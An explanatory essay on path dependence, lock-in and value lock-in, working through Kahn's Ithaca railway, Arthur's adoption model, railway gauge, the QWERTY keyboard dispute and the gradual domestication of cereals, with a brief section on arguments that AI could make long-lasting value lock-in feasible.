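# Value lock-in and path dependence from gradual, unplanned technological change

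## What path dependence, lock-in and value lock-in mean

In 1966 the Cornell University economist Alfred E. Kahn published "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". The essay describes how customers decide about one purchase at a time and a firm then makes a single large decision based on the total, with a result that many people regret. It is an early account of unplanned change, meaning a large result that nobody chose and that grew out of many choices people made for other reasons. Economists later studied why such results last, under the names path dependence and lock-in. More recently, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether a society's values could also become fixed, a possibility they call value lock-in.

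### The railway at Ithaca

Kahn had in mind the railway that served Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that in the 1950s the passenger train was the only reliable way to reach the city in all seasons and weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. The company earned too little to continue the service and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters who had often avoided it. Travellers' separate choices about how to make each trip had led the company to a single decision about whether the line would exist at all.

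Suppose driving on fine days saves each of 1,000 residents $30 a year, but each would have paid $50 a year to keep the line open for snowy days. If they all drive on fine days and the line closes, each is $20 a year worse off, and the town loses $20,000 a year.

Foresight does not help the residents. One who sees the closure coming and keeps taking the train gives up the $30 they would save by driving on fine days, but barely changes the railway's revenue, so whether the line survives depends on the other riders. The town has no way to choose directly whether to keep the railway, and Kahn suggested a test for whether this did harm. He proposed asking each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledge is larger than what the resident actually spends on tickets, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn found that his own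 pledge would have been larger than his spending.

If the snow service had been worth only $20 to each resident, the closure would have left everyone $10 better off, even though nobody planned it. So the fact that nobody chose a result is not evidence that it is bad. Kahn claimed only that when a hundred customers each pick an option, they would not necessarily have voted for the combined result. They can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

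The pattern can also occur outside markets. The ecologist William Odum pointed out in 1982 that almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts had disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Owners and local officials had converted it in hundreds of small tracts, and no one ever decided what should happen to the marshes as a whole. Besides taking away something people want, such as Ithaca's train, the pattern can leave them with something they don't want. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "product trap" for goods that people consume if they exist, even though they would collectively prefer a world without them, and gives social media as an example, according to UBS Center (2026). People presumably keep using such a product because giving it up alone would leave them worse off than giving it up together.

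It is often impossible to know whether people would have refused a large change if it had been offered as a single choice. Living Economics, a teaching site that paraphrases Kahn, imagines a visitor from space who offers the public the car on the condition that it also accept 40,000 deaths a year and suburban sprawl. The public might have declined, but anyone who answers today grew up among cars, and the site notes that a long series of purchases can change the buyers' tastes. Unplanned change may therefore affect people's values as well as how they travel.

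### Path dependence, switching cost and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. A switching cost is what a person or society must give up to leave an established technique or practice. Lock-in is a state in which one of several outcomes that were once possible has become very likely to last. Economists use the term more narrowly, for an outcome that small incentives no longer change.

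In the invented town, keeping the line open costs residents $30,000 a year in forgone savings and gives them $50,000 worth of security in winter, a net gain of $20,000 a year. Now suppose the line has closed, the company has sold the carriages and torn up the track, and rebuilding would cost $1 million, which is the switching cost. At $20,000 a year, the investment would take fifty years to pay back, before interest. Two towns with the same people, weather and tastes can therefore sensibly make opposite choices because one closed its line in 1959, and this is what path dependence means. A state grant of $100,000 would shorten the payback period to forty-five years but probably change nobody's mind, which is lock-in in the economists' sense.

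Service can also get worse before the closure. Living Economics explains that as travellers left the railways, the companies found it harder to attract capital and competent managers, so service declined and driving became the more sensible choice for the next traveller. The reverse happens when a technology has increasing returns to adoption, meaning that it becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. The economist Brian Arthur built a well-known model of competing technologies on this property.

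Paul David, who with Arthur brought path dependence into economics in the 1980s, warned that the word "lock-in" can mislead. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) quotes his caution that a hasty reader may suppose that past events somehow created the stability of the outcome. Explaining how an outcome came about does not fully explain why it lasts. In the invented town, the closure explains why there are no trains now, but the price of track keeps them from returning. If track became cheap, the closure would soon stop mattering.

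The review by Goldstein and colleagues also describes how different fields use the idea. Sociologists apply it to behaviour that habit, culture or organisation has made hard to abandon, and political scientists to decisions whose timing made them too difficult to reverse. Energy researchers speak of "carbon lock-in", where fuel technologies, institutions and social habits support one another. The obstacles to change differ. Money has already been spent on pipes and roads, so an alternative has to compete with what is already built. People have skills and expectations that fit existing laws and bureaucratic routines, and a cheaper machine would not change those skills or expectations.

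### Techniques, practices and values

Techniques, practices and values can all become fixed, and accounts of technological change often fail to distinguish them. A technique is a way of doing something, usually with particular equipment, such as running trains on track of a certain width. A practice is something people regularly do, such as driving to work. A value is what a person or society holds to be good or important.

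The Behavioural Insights Team (2025) describe how a practice might become fixed, with the use of AI at work as their example. Repeated use becomes habit, and people then build their routines and expectations around it. Alternatives become harder to adopt even when they are no worse. After that, a preference for the familiar and the organisation's own processes and culture keep the default in place even when something better comes along. This is a plausible forecast about early adoption, and none of its steps requires anyone to change their mind about what is good. It isn't clear that anyone in Ithaca did either. Travellers there had changed their practice years before 1959, but their dismay at the closure suggests that they still valued having a train.

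Norms are distinct from both practices and values. A norm is a shared rule about what people should do, backed by approval or disapproval. For example, train passengers are expected to give up a seat to an old person, and others will frown at someone who doesn't. Respect for the old is the value that supports this norm. If a town loses its trains, the rule about seats no longer applies there, but the same respect may require people to offer an old neighbour a lift to the doctor. So a norm can disappear while the value behind it remains. A norm can also outlast its value, when people keep obeying a rule that few of them privately believe in because each expects the others to disapprove of breaking it.

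Changes in practices, norms and values require different evidence. A fall in ticket sales is evidence that a practice has changed. Showing that a norm has changed requires evidence about approval and disapproval, such as people no longer scolding those who break the rule, or no longer hiding it when they break it themselves. A change in values is harder to establish. The usual evidence is a survey that asks what is right or important, but a survey alone is weak evidence because a new norm also changes what people will admit to an interviewer. It helps to look at places where the practical reason for a view has gone. If people keep the view after moving somewhere it brings them no advantage, and their children hold it too, then cultural transmission (the passing of beliefs and norms from parents, peers and institutions to the next generation) is a better explanation than convenience. Persistence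 studies look for traces of this kind by statistically linking a historical condition to attitudes or outcomes generations later. It is hard to isolate the effect of that condition because places with different histories also differ in many other ways.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a long study of how stable future institutions could be, describes two ways a new technology could affect values. First, it may favour groups with certain values, so that those groups gain influence and others copy their more useful practices. The study gives the example of farming, which led more people to live close together. This favoured hierarchical politics and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Second, a technology may change how people communicate and therefore which ideas spread easily, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Both can happen without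 anyone intending to change values.

### Value lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time, and a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial probability afterward. Their definition of global value lock-in applies this to the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, these actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it.

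Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten value systems each have a one in ten chance of guiding the most powerful governments of the distant future. Some change then raises the combined probability of two of them to 98 percent. On this definition, lock-in has occurred even though nobody can say which of the two will prevail, because the other eight have become very unlikely.

An ignorant observer may be uncertain about a matter that is already settled, so it matters whose uncertainty one measures. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats things like the weather as random. Global value lock-in, as they use the term, lasts for at least millions of years. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human) would make this feasible, because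 such systems could preserve a goal and pursue it with little or no drift. They add that less capable AI, or the right combination of other technologies, might be enough. No belief that came with the plough or the car has lasted nearly that long. History provides only narrower cases, in which the range of values that people seriously considered shrank in some region for some generations.

Other writers define the term by whether change is possible. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered", and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* describes key aspects of the future that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid such wording because it requires saying who is unable to change what, which is hard to settle if, for example, someone has created beings who simply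 prefer that nothing change. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their own definition lumps together a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but, after long reflection, is unlikely to change its mind.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows, but he finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that concern him most, the people in power could change course but never will. Defining lock-in as a state that lasts is also difficult, because the result depends on how specifically the state is described. Under a loose description, a good society that endures for thousands of years counts as locked in, an example from the footnotes in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection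 that includes the essay. A society stuck in endless cycles of boom and bust doesn't count under a strict description, since it never stays the same. There is also no sharp line at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its fall "significant". MacAskill concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, and prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". A founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research grants in the post *Here Are The Pathways* that this term may be more precise, but keeps "lock-in" because it is shorter and gets the point across.

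MacAskill uses the concept to answer the common objection that the effects of anything done today eventually fade, unless it prevents or causes human extinction. He replies that an effect can matter in the very long run if it meets three conditions: it could easily have gone otherwise (contingency), it lasts for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation (persistence), and it predictably changes the expected value of the future (significance). Expected value here is the average of how good the possible futures are, each weighted by its probability.

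Many things meet only one or two of the conditions. A discovery that several people were about to make may last forever, but someone else would have made it anyway. Fashions could easily have been different, but they don't last long. The side of the road on which a country drives may be both accidental and durable, but it has very little effect on how well anyone's life goes. The word "predictably" rules out many more things, because a trivial event can alter everything that follows without giving anyone reason to expect the change to be for the better or the worse.

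One objection to the idea of value lock-in is that values have never stopped changing so far. MacAskill responds with the analogy of a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The analogy shows how unpredictable change can end, but gives no reason to think that changes in values will. MacAskill also expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, but this figure is a personal judgement that depends on particular claims about future technology.

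### Lock-in that someone seeks and lock-in that nobody seeks

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who stopped the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten and put up monuments whose names meant that they would stand forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and many of the monuments came down. Pope Innocent III was more successful, by MacAskill's account in the Forethought essay. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe.

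Values might also stop changing without any such campaign. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents deviation. In the other, there is no ruler, and competition among many evolving groups in a stable environment makes the "fittest" values the most common. Hanson doubts the takeover story, partly because firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Finnveden and colleagues mostly study deliberate efforts at stability, but they allow that the world's values might stabilise by default if invention had ended, people no longer died, anyone could easily give an AI system any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage.

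Many cases are partly planned and partly accidental. AI companies write guidelines for how their models should behave, and they present these as provisional. OpenAI aims its document at most three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour they specify now will still strongly influence later, more powerful models. If that is right, the companies chose the content deliberately but did not plan how long its influence would last. The reverse must also be common, where people come to depend on a result that nobody planned and then defend it.

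Lock-in can preserve good values as well as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as something people might want to secure for a very long time, and they think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. An institution could resist every change except those that people endorse, for example through democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill's book describes a related "lock-in paradox", in which a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values is itself a likely source of the danger. This objection applies much more strongly to a world authority than to a bill of rights that citizens can amend. People will also disagree about which arrangements deserve protection, and Goldstein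 and colleagues rightly ask whose perspective determines that an outcome is sub-optimal.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to a keyboard, a crop or a contraceptive.

1. What did each small step improve, and for whom? A drive out of Ithaca on a fine day was cheaper and more comfortable than the train. Where no local gain of this sort turns up, someone may have planned the change after all.
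2. Did values change, or only techniques, practices and norms? Wide use of a tool does not settle this, and neither does a shift in what people say in public.
3. What held the result in place? It may have been the cost of new equipment, a law, the disapproval of neighbours or what parents taught their children, and a subsidy that deals with the cost of equipment will do little about the neighbours.
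4. Did anyone reverse it? A reversal shows that the result was never locked in, or else that something removed whatever was holding it. If nobody has reversed it, the reason may be a high switching cost, or it may be that people like the result and have no wish to leave.

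## Railway gauge and the typewriter keyboard

A railway's gauge is the distance between its two rails. The most common one, 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm), began with horse-drawn coal carts. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in "Path Dependence" (EH.Net encyclopedia, 2008), traces it to a small group of mines near Newcastle in northern England, where the engineer George Stephenson gained early experience on a primitive tramway. Stephenson used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, and many of the first railway builders in Britain, continental Europe and North America took that line as their model. More than half of the world's railway routes now use this gauge, including lines where trains run at 300 kilometres per hour.

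Technical merit does not explain this success. Stephenson never worked out what width would suit a steam railway best, and most engineers since have preferred a broader gauge. The rival team for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks the gauge of the world's railways might be very different today if that team had won, or if Stephenson had trained at almost any other mine.

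Later choices of gauge made sense to the people who made them. A new railway could exchange trains with its neighbour if their gauges matched, so new railways nearly always adopted the neighbour's gauge, even when their engineers would have preferred another. In a region with no railway yet, the choice depended on who was in charge and what engineers believed at the time. From the late 1830s locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge too cramped for more powerful engines, and several regions started with broad track. Better locomotive design soon removed most of broad track's advantage. By the 1860s some engineers favoured narrow track, which can follow sharper curves through mountains. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and many regions kept their first gauge long after the original reason for choosing it no longer applied.

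### Why the gauge outlasted the first railways

The track and carriages of the early nineteenth century wore out long ago, so durable equipment cannot be the whole explanation. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, named three conditions that together can lock in a technique. He was writing about keyboards, but Puffert shows that the same conditions apply to railways.

- **Technical interrelatedness** means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. A railway that replaces a worn-out carriage must buy one that fits its track, and when the track wears out, the new track must fit the carriages. Railways almost never replace everything at once.
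- **Increasing returns** come from through traffic. The more lines share a gauge, the more places a train can reach without passengers changing or workers reloading the freight.
- **Investment that is hard to reverse** includes track and locomotives, and also skills. Nobody can sell a skill to pay for learning a different one.

The first two make it impractical for a railway to change gradually or alone. The third creates the switching cost if everyone changes together.

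### Arthur's model

These conditions explain why a gauge lasts, but not how one of several first gets ahead. Arthur (1983) modeled that earlier stage in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose in turn, each when their old machine breaks down, so they cannot wait to see which technology does better. Each person takes whichever benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. Later adoptions do not change that benefit, and nobody owns or promotes either technology.

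Half of the adopters, whom Arthur calls R-agents, have a natural preference for A. The other half, the S-agents, prefer B. An outside observer knows all of this but not the order in which people will arrive, which depends on small events such as the day a machine happens to fail. To the observer, each arrival is like the toss of a coin. Puffert gives these payoffs, adapted from a later version of the model:

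| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-agent choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| R-agent choosing B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-agent choosing A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-agent choosing B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

At first everyone follows their own taste. An S-agent's preference for B is worth 2, and each adoption by which A leads offsets 0.1 of it, so a lead of 20 cancels the preference. Once A leads by more than 20, S-agents choose A as well, so every later adopter adds to the lead and B never gains another user. If B gets more than 20 ahead, the same thing happens to A.

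Suppose 21 R-agents and 21 S-agents each adopt A or B. If the R-agents all come first, A is 21 ahead when the first S-agent arrives, and all 42 choose A. If the S-agents all come first, all 42 choose B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets 21 users. The three cases differ only in the order in which the same people arrive.

Until one side wins, A's lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability at each adoption. The points at which everyone starts to choose the leader are absorbing barriers, because a walk that reaches one cannot come back. A random walk typically strays from its starting point by about the square root of the number of steps, so the lead is likely to be around 10 after 100 adoptions and around 20 after 400. Lock-in therefore takes slightly more than 400 adoptions on average, since the lead has to pass 20. It is certain to happen eventually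 if people keep arriving.

In this example, each technology is equally likely to win. If the R-agents' preference for A were worth 4 instead of 2, they would keep choosing A until B led by more than 40, and A's chance of winning would rise to about two in three. The observer can therefore calculate the odds but cannot predict which technology will win.

Increasing returns are essential to this result. Some technologies get worse with use. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. If both competing technologies get worse with use, people turn away from whichever is ahead, and the market settles near an even split regardless of the order in which adopters arrive. Arthur also notes that two technologies may share the market if each stops improving after a certain number of adoptions.

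The model also shows why small incentives stop working as A's lead grows. When A leads by 21, an S-agent gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy for B of slightly more than 0.1 would change that person's mind. When A leads by 200, the gain is 18. To get S-agents to go back to B, a government would then have to pay each of them more than 18, and R-agents even more.

### A better technology that starts worse

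In that example neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur used a second set of payoffs to show how people might settle on the worse of two options. In this set all the adopters are alike, and B starts out worse than A but improves three times as fast.

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Anyone choosing B | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |

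Suppose technology A gives its next adopter a benefit of 10 + 0.1*n* and technology B gives 4 + 0.3*n*, where *n* is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, and the gap grows with each adoption, so nobody ever chooses B. The numbers from 0 to 99 add up to 4,950, so 100 adopters of A receive a total of 1,000 + 0.1 × 4,950 = 1,495. If they had all chosen B, they would have received 400 + 0.3 × 4,950 = 1,885. Although each person made the best choice available, the group received 390 less than it could have. The first thirty adopters are better off than if everyone had chosen B, the thirty-first does equally well either way, and the remaining 69 are worse off because of the early adopters' choice.

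This example has increasing returns and lock-in, but no path dependence, because the adopters are all alike and A wins whatever order they choose in. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005), the political scientist Scott Page argues that people often confuse increasing returns with path dependence. His example is the petrol car, which competed with steam and electric cars around 1900. All three improved with use, but Page thinks petrol had so much more to gain that it would win even if history ran a million times. Arthur thinks petrol won almost by accident, by gaining a small temporary lead between 1896 and 1898 that steam could never overcome. Both accounts involve increasing returns, so deciding between them would take evidence about how good steam cars could have become.

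Path dependence can also occur without increasing returns. Page imagines an urn that holds one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Red is paired with maroon, and green with brown. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the paired colour. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But drawing red or maroon raises their combined share, and the early draws strongly affect its long-run value. Two institutions that support each other could persist in a similar way, even if neither would reinforce itself alone.

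### Could someone have paid for the better technology?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), object that Arthur's second example leaves out anyone with a reason to fix the problem. Suppose a company owns B and knows the payoffs. To make B as attractive as A, it would have to pay the first adopter 6, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, for a total of 63. After that, B is at least as good as an untried A, and people will choose it without being paid. The company could charge the next 80 adopters up to 948 in total before A became the better deal, so the 63 would be an excellent investment.

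Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new district and earns the money back from higher rents once the district is busy. A patent can give an inventor a similar incentive to subsidize early users. They add that in many real cases, such as a video format, each user's benefit depends on how many people eventually join. If everyone expects many users and knows that B will be better at that scale, they may all choose B without a subsidy. This argument requires people to be very confident that others will choose B, because someone who expects most people to choose A should choose A too.

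Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. First-degree path dependence is harmless, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because they happened to start that way. Second-degree path dependence leads to a result that people regret, but nobody could have known better when they made the choice. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake, in which people did not take a better option even though it was known and worth its full cost, including the cost of organising the change. In the example, settling on A is second-degree if nobody could tell how quickly B would improve, and third-degree if somebody could tell and the payment of 63 was feasible but nobody made it. They argue that only the third degree is a market failure, and that no one has documented a convincing case.

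Their main test is the home video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax machines in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. The cassette was the size of a paperback and at first held one hour. Cassettes for the rival VHS system were larger and could hold more tape, and the VHS machines that RCA introduced in the summer of 1977 recorded for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Betamax's early lead did not keep buyers from a product that did something they wanted. Puffert accepts that Betamax was not the better system for consumers, but he also reports research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. On that account, strategy and a difference in quality gave VHS its lead, and increasing returns helped turn that lead into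 a near monopoly.

### Replies to the critique

David replies in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) that third-degree path dependence is almost empty by definition. If everyone knew that a change would benefit them all, even after paying its full costs, rational people would already have made it. Finding few such cases is therefore weak evidence of how often history matters. David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean only that an outcome is stable, whether or not it is good.

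David also argues that the cost of a remedy can itself be a loss caused by history. If the owner of B arrives only after 100 people have adopted A, a newcomer gets 20 from A and 4 from B. The owner then has to subsidise 54 adoptions at a cost of about 435. That might still be a good investment, but about 372 of it is needed only because people started with A. David's example is the computer programs that threatened to fail at the start of the year 2000. He estimated in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) that repairing them would probably cost $300 billion. Such work counts as productive investment, although people could have avoided some of it by writing the programs differently.

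Puffert replies that the railway builders of the 1830s mostly wanted to serve local traffic and could not have known that passengers and freight would one day cross continents, so no sponsor would have paid for a common gauge. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and regard it as no challenge to standard economics. But it is the most important of the three degrees for understanding unplanned change, because people who adopt something new rarely know what it will lead to.

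Britain's continued use of small coal wagons is harder to blame on a lack of foresight. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915, yet they stayed in use until the middle of the century. Puffert cites Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. But collieries and other private owners held many of the old wagons, and the law required railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. The historian Va Nee Van Vleck has defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited from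 this. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law earlier, so it is still unclear whether the case counts as third-degree path dependence.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example of lock-in to an inferior technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical guide to the model, presents it as an example without mentioning that this is disputed. By David's account in the 1985 article, the layout came from Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's type bars struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and jammed if the typist hit keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout, putting all the letters of TYPE WRITER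 in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon brought out typewriters without type bars, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. QWERTY could still have lost, but when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. This encouraged offices to buy machines that trained typists could use, and learners to study the layout that most offices owned. Retraining typists was harder than changing a machine's keys, which manufacturers could do cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

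David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival keyboard in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to it became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001), a largely sympathetic review, summarises their findings. The Navy's 1944 study had serious flaws, including the way it cut down its sample of QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis strongly suspect that Dvorak, who owned the patent and was then the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, helped to run the experiment. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful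 test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. He found that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard was no better than giving them more training on QWERTY, and that retraining would never recover its cost. David's article does not mention Strong's study, which has faults of its own.

Dvorak's keyboard may still be slightly better. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent, while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Suppose someone types for four hours a day and needs 100 hours to retrain (both invented figures). A 4 percent gain in speed would save about nine minutes a day, so it would take about 650 working days to recover the retraining time. With a 10 percent gain, it would take about 275. Both are far longer than the ten days in the Navy's report. Puffert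 accepts that switching is not worthwhile.

Even if the keyboards were equally good, early luck might have decided which one won. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that typewriter makers competed hard and could have trained typists on their own layouts. Puffert replies that the pair give no evidence that makers did so in the years that mattered, whereas David showed that independent schools and manuals taught QWERTY. Work by the economist Neil Kay supports both sides. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations and searches to test supposed myths about the keyboard's origins and found strong support for David's arguments. But Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient for the problems of their own time and place. These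 findings are compatible because a layout can suit the machines of the 1870s and still owe its later survival to the number of people who know it.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David, in a 1999 essay, called this test circular because it assumes that markets would correct any mistake worth worrying about. He is right that the company's decision cannot show whether a different start would have been better for everyone, but the test does put a limit on the present loss. A company that size could buy its own keyboards and run its own courses, so if Dvorak's layout repaid retraining in ten days, at least a few large employers should have noticed. By 1985 the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak's layout, and David doubted that many people would use it.

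### Changing the gauge on purpose

Governments and railway companies have sometimes intervened to end a mixture of gauges. In Britain, the Great Western Railway had built its lines to a gauge of about 7 feet, and passengers and goods had to change trains wherever its track met Stephenson's. Parliament's Gauge Act of 1846 required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use 4 feet 8.5 inches, the gauge that already had far more track, unless a special Act allowed otherwise. The Gauge Act did not make the Great Western convert, and the company kept some broad-gauge track until 1892.

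North American railways standardised largely through their own efforts. Once demand for long-distance traffic grew, companies merged into larger systems or agreed with their neighbours to adopt a common gauge. This is the kind of purposeful correction that Liebowitz and Margolis expect, and Puffert finds that it removed much of the worst inefficiency fairly quickly. It worked less well where separate networks had grown large before anyone saw the value of joining them. When Puffert was writing, Australia and Argentina each still had three regional gauges, and Spain's gauge still differed from France's because converting the Spanish railways would have cost an estimated $5 billion.

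None of these changes came from a new search for the best gauge. Wherever a mixture of gauges gave way to a single one, it was one of the earliest gauges. Many engineers would now choose a broader gauge but do not think the gain is worth the cost of conversion. Arthur's model suggests that a government can steer the outcome most easily at the start, when a small push might be enough, but that is also when it knows least about which technology will turn out better. Later, it may have to move everyone at once, as Sweden did in 1967 when its drivers changed to the other side of the road.

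### No change in moral values

Railway gauge and the keyboard are unusually clear examples of lock-in because only a technique became fixed. Engineers argued about gauge in terms of speed, cost and comfort. A passenger who had to change trains at the Spanish border might have been annoyed, but had no reason to object to Spain's gauge on moral grounds. Similarly, someone who learns Dvorak's layout may struggle with a colleague's computer, but the colleague is unlikely to disapprove of their choice.

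The typewriter itself may have affected values more than the layout of its keys did. David mentions that typists were increasingly women, and a new kind of office job could have changed what people thought women should do. But that would have happened with any layout. QWERTY and Stephenson's gauge could survive without parents teaching their children that these standards were right. Both lasted because people had equipment and skills that needed to match those of others, so given enough money and an agreed date, people could replace them without changing their minds about what is good.

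## The adoption of farming

Farming may have changed both how people worked and what they thought was right, whereas railway gauge and the typewriter keyboard changed only how people worked. Until about 12,000 years ago, people everywhere lived on wild plants and animals. By 5,000 years ago, the first states had arisen in Mesopotamia and Egypt, and they depended on farmed grain. The people who first took up farming could not have known what it would lead to. They did so independently in many parts of the world, perhaps more than twenty by the count in Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*.

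### Small steps from gathering to sowing

People in southwest Asia ate wild wheat and barley long before anyone farmed. At Jeftelik in western Syria they were cutting wild cereals with sickles about 14,000 years ago, although *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that this was a minor part of how they obtained plant food. The next steps are hard to see in archaeological remains. People might have driven gazelles away from a good stand of barley, scattered grain on a bare patch or kept some seed for the following year. A full store of grain would have given a family a reason to stay near it. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* argues that, whatever the exact order, a slow transition must have consisted of distinct steps that each gave people slightly more control over their food.

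In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) studied this early stage at Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two villages in southern Jordan. The weeds among the harvested grain were mostly kinds that grow in undisturbed soil, so the villagers probably did not till the ground every year. They may have resown the wild stands from time to time and kept grazing animals off them.

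Domestication changes the plant. An ear of wild barley shatters when ripe and drops its grain, which is how the plant seeds itself. In a few plants, a mutation keeps the ear whole. These plants reproduce badly in the wild, but a person who harvests late collects a larger share of their grain than of other plants' grain, much of which has already fallen. If that person sows some of the harvest, slightly more plants in the next crop have the mutation. Eventually, without anyone intending it, most of the crop cannot spread unless people thresh and sow it.

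Cereal ears leave a smooth scar where they break if they are wild and a rough one if they are domesticated. Whitlam and colleagues counted these scars at el-Hemmeh and found that the barley and emmer wheat were still wild between about 11,400 and 10,700 years ago. Both were domesticated in a later village on the same site, 9,500 to 9,000 years ago. The dates for other crops come from Fuller and colleagues, and those for rice come from *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice*.

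| Crop and region | When non-shattering plants were dominant | How long the change took |
|---|---|---|
| Barley, emmer and einkorn wheat, southwest Asia | 9,500 to 8,300 years ago | At least 2,000 to 2,500 years |
| Rice, lower Yangtze valley | By 7,000 years ago | Probably about as long as wheat and barley |
| Maize, Balsas region of Mexico | By 8,700 years ago | Unknown |
| Pearl millet, Mali | By 4,000 years ago | At least 1,000 to 2,000 years |

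If the share of non-shattering plants rose steadily from 10 to 90 percent over 2,000 years, it rose by four percentage points a century, too slowly for any farmer to notice.

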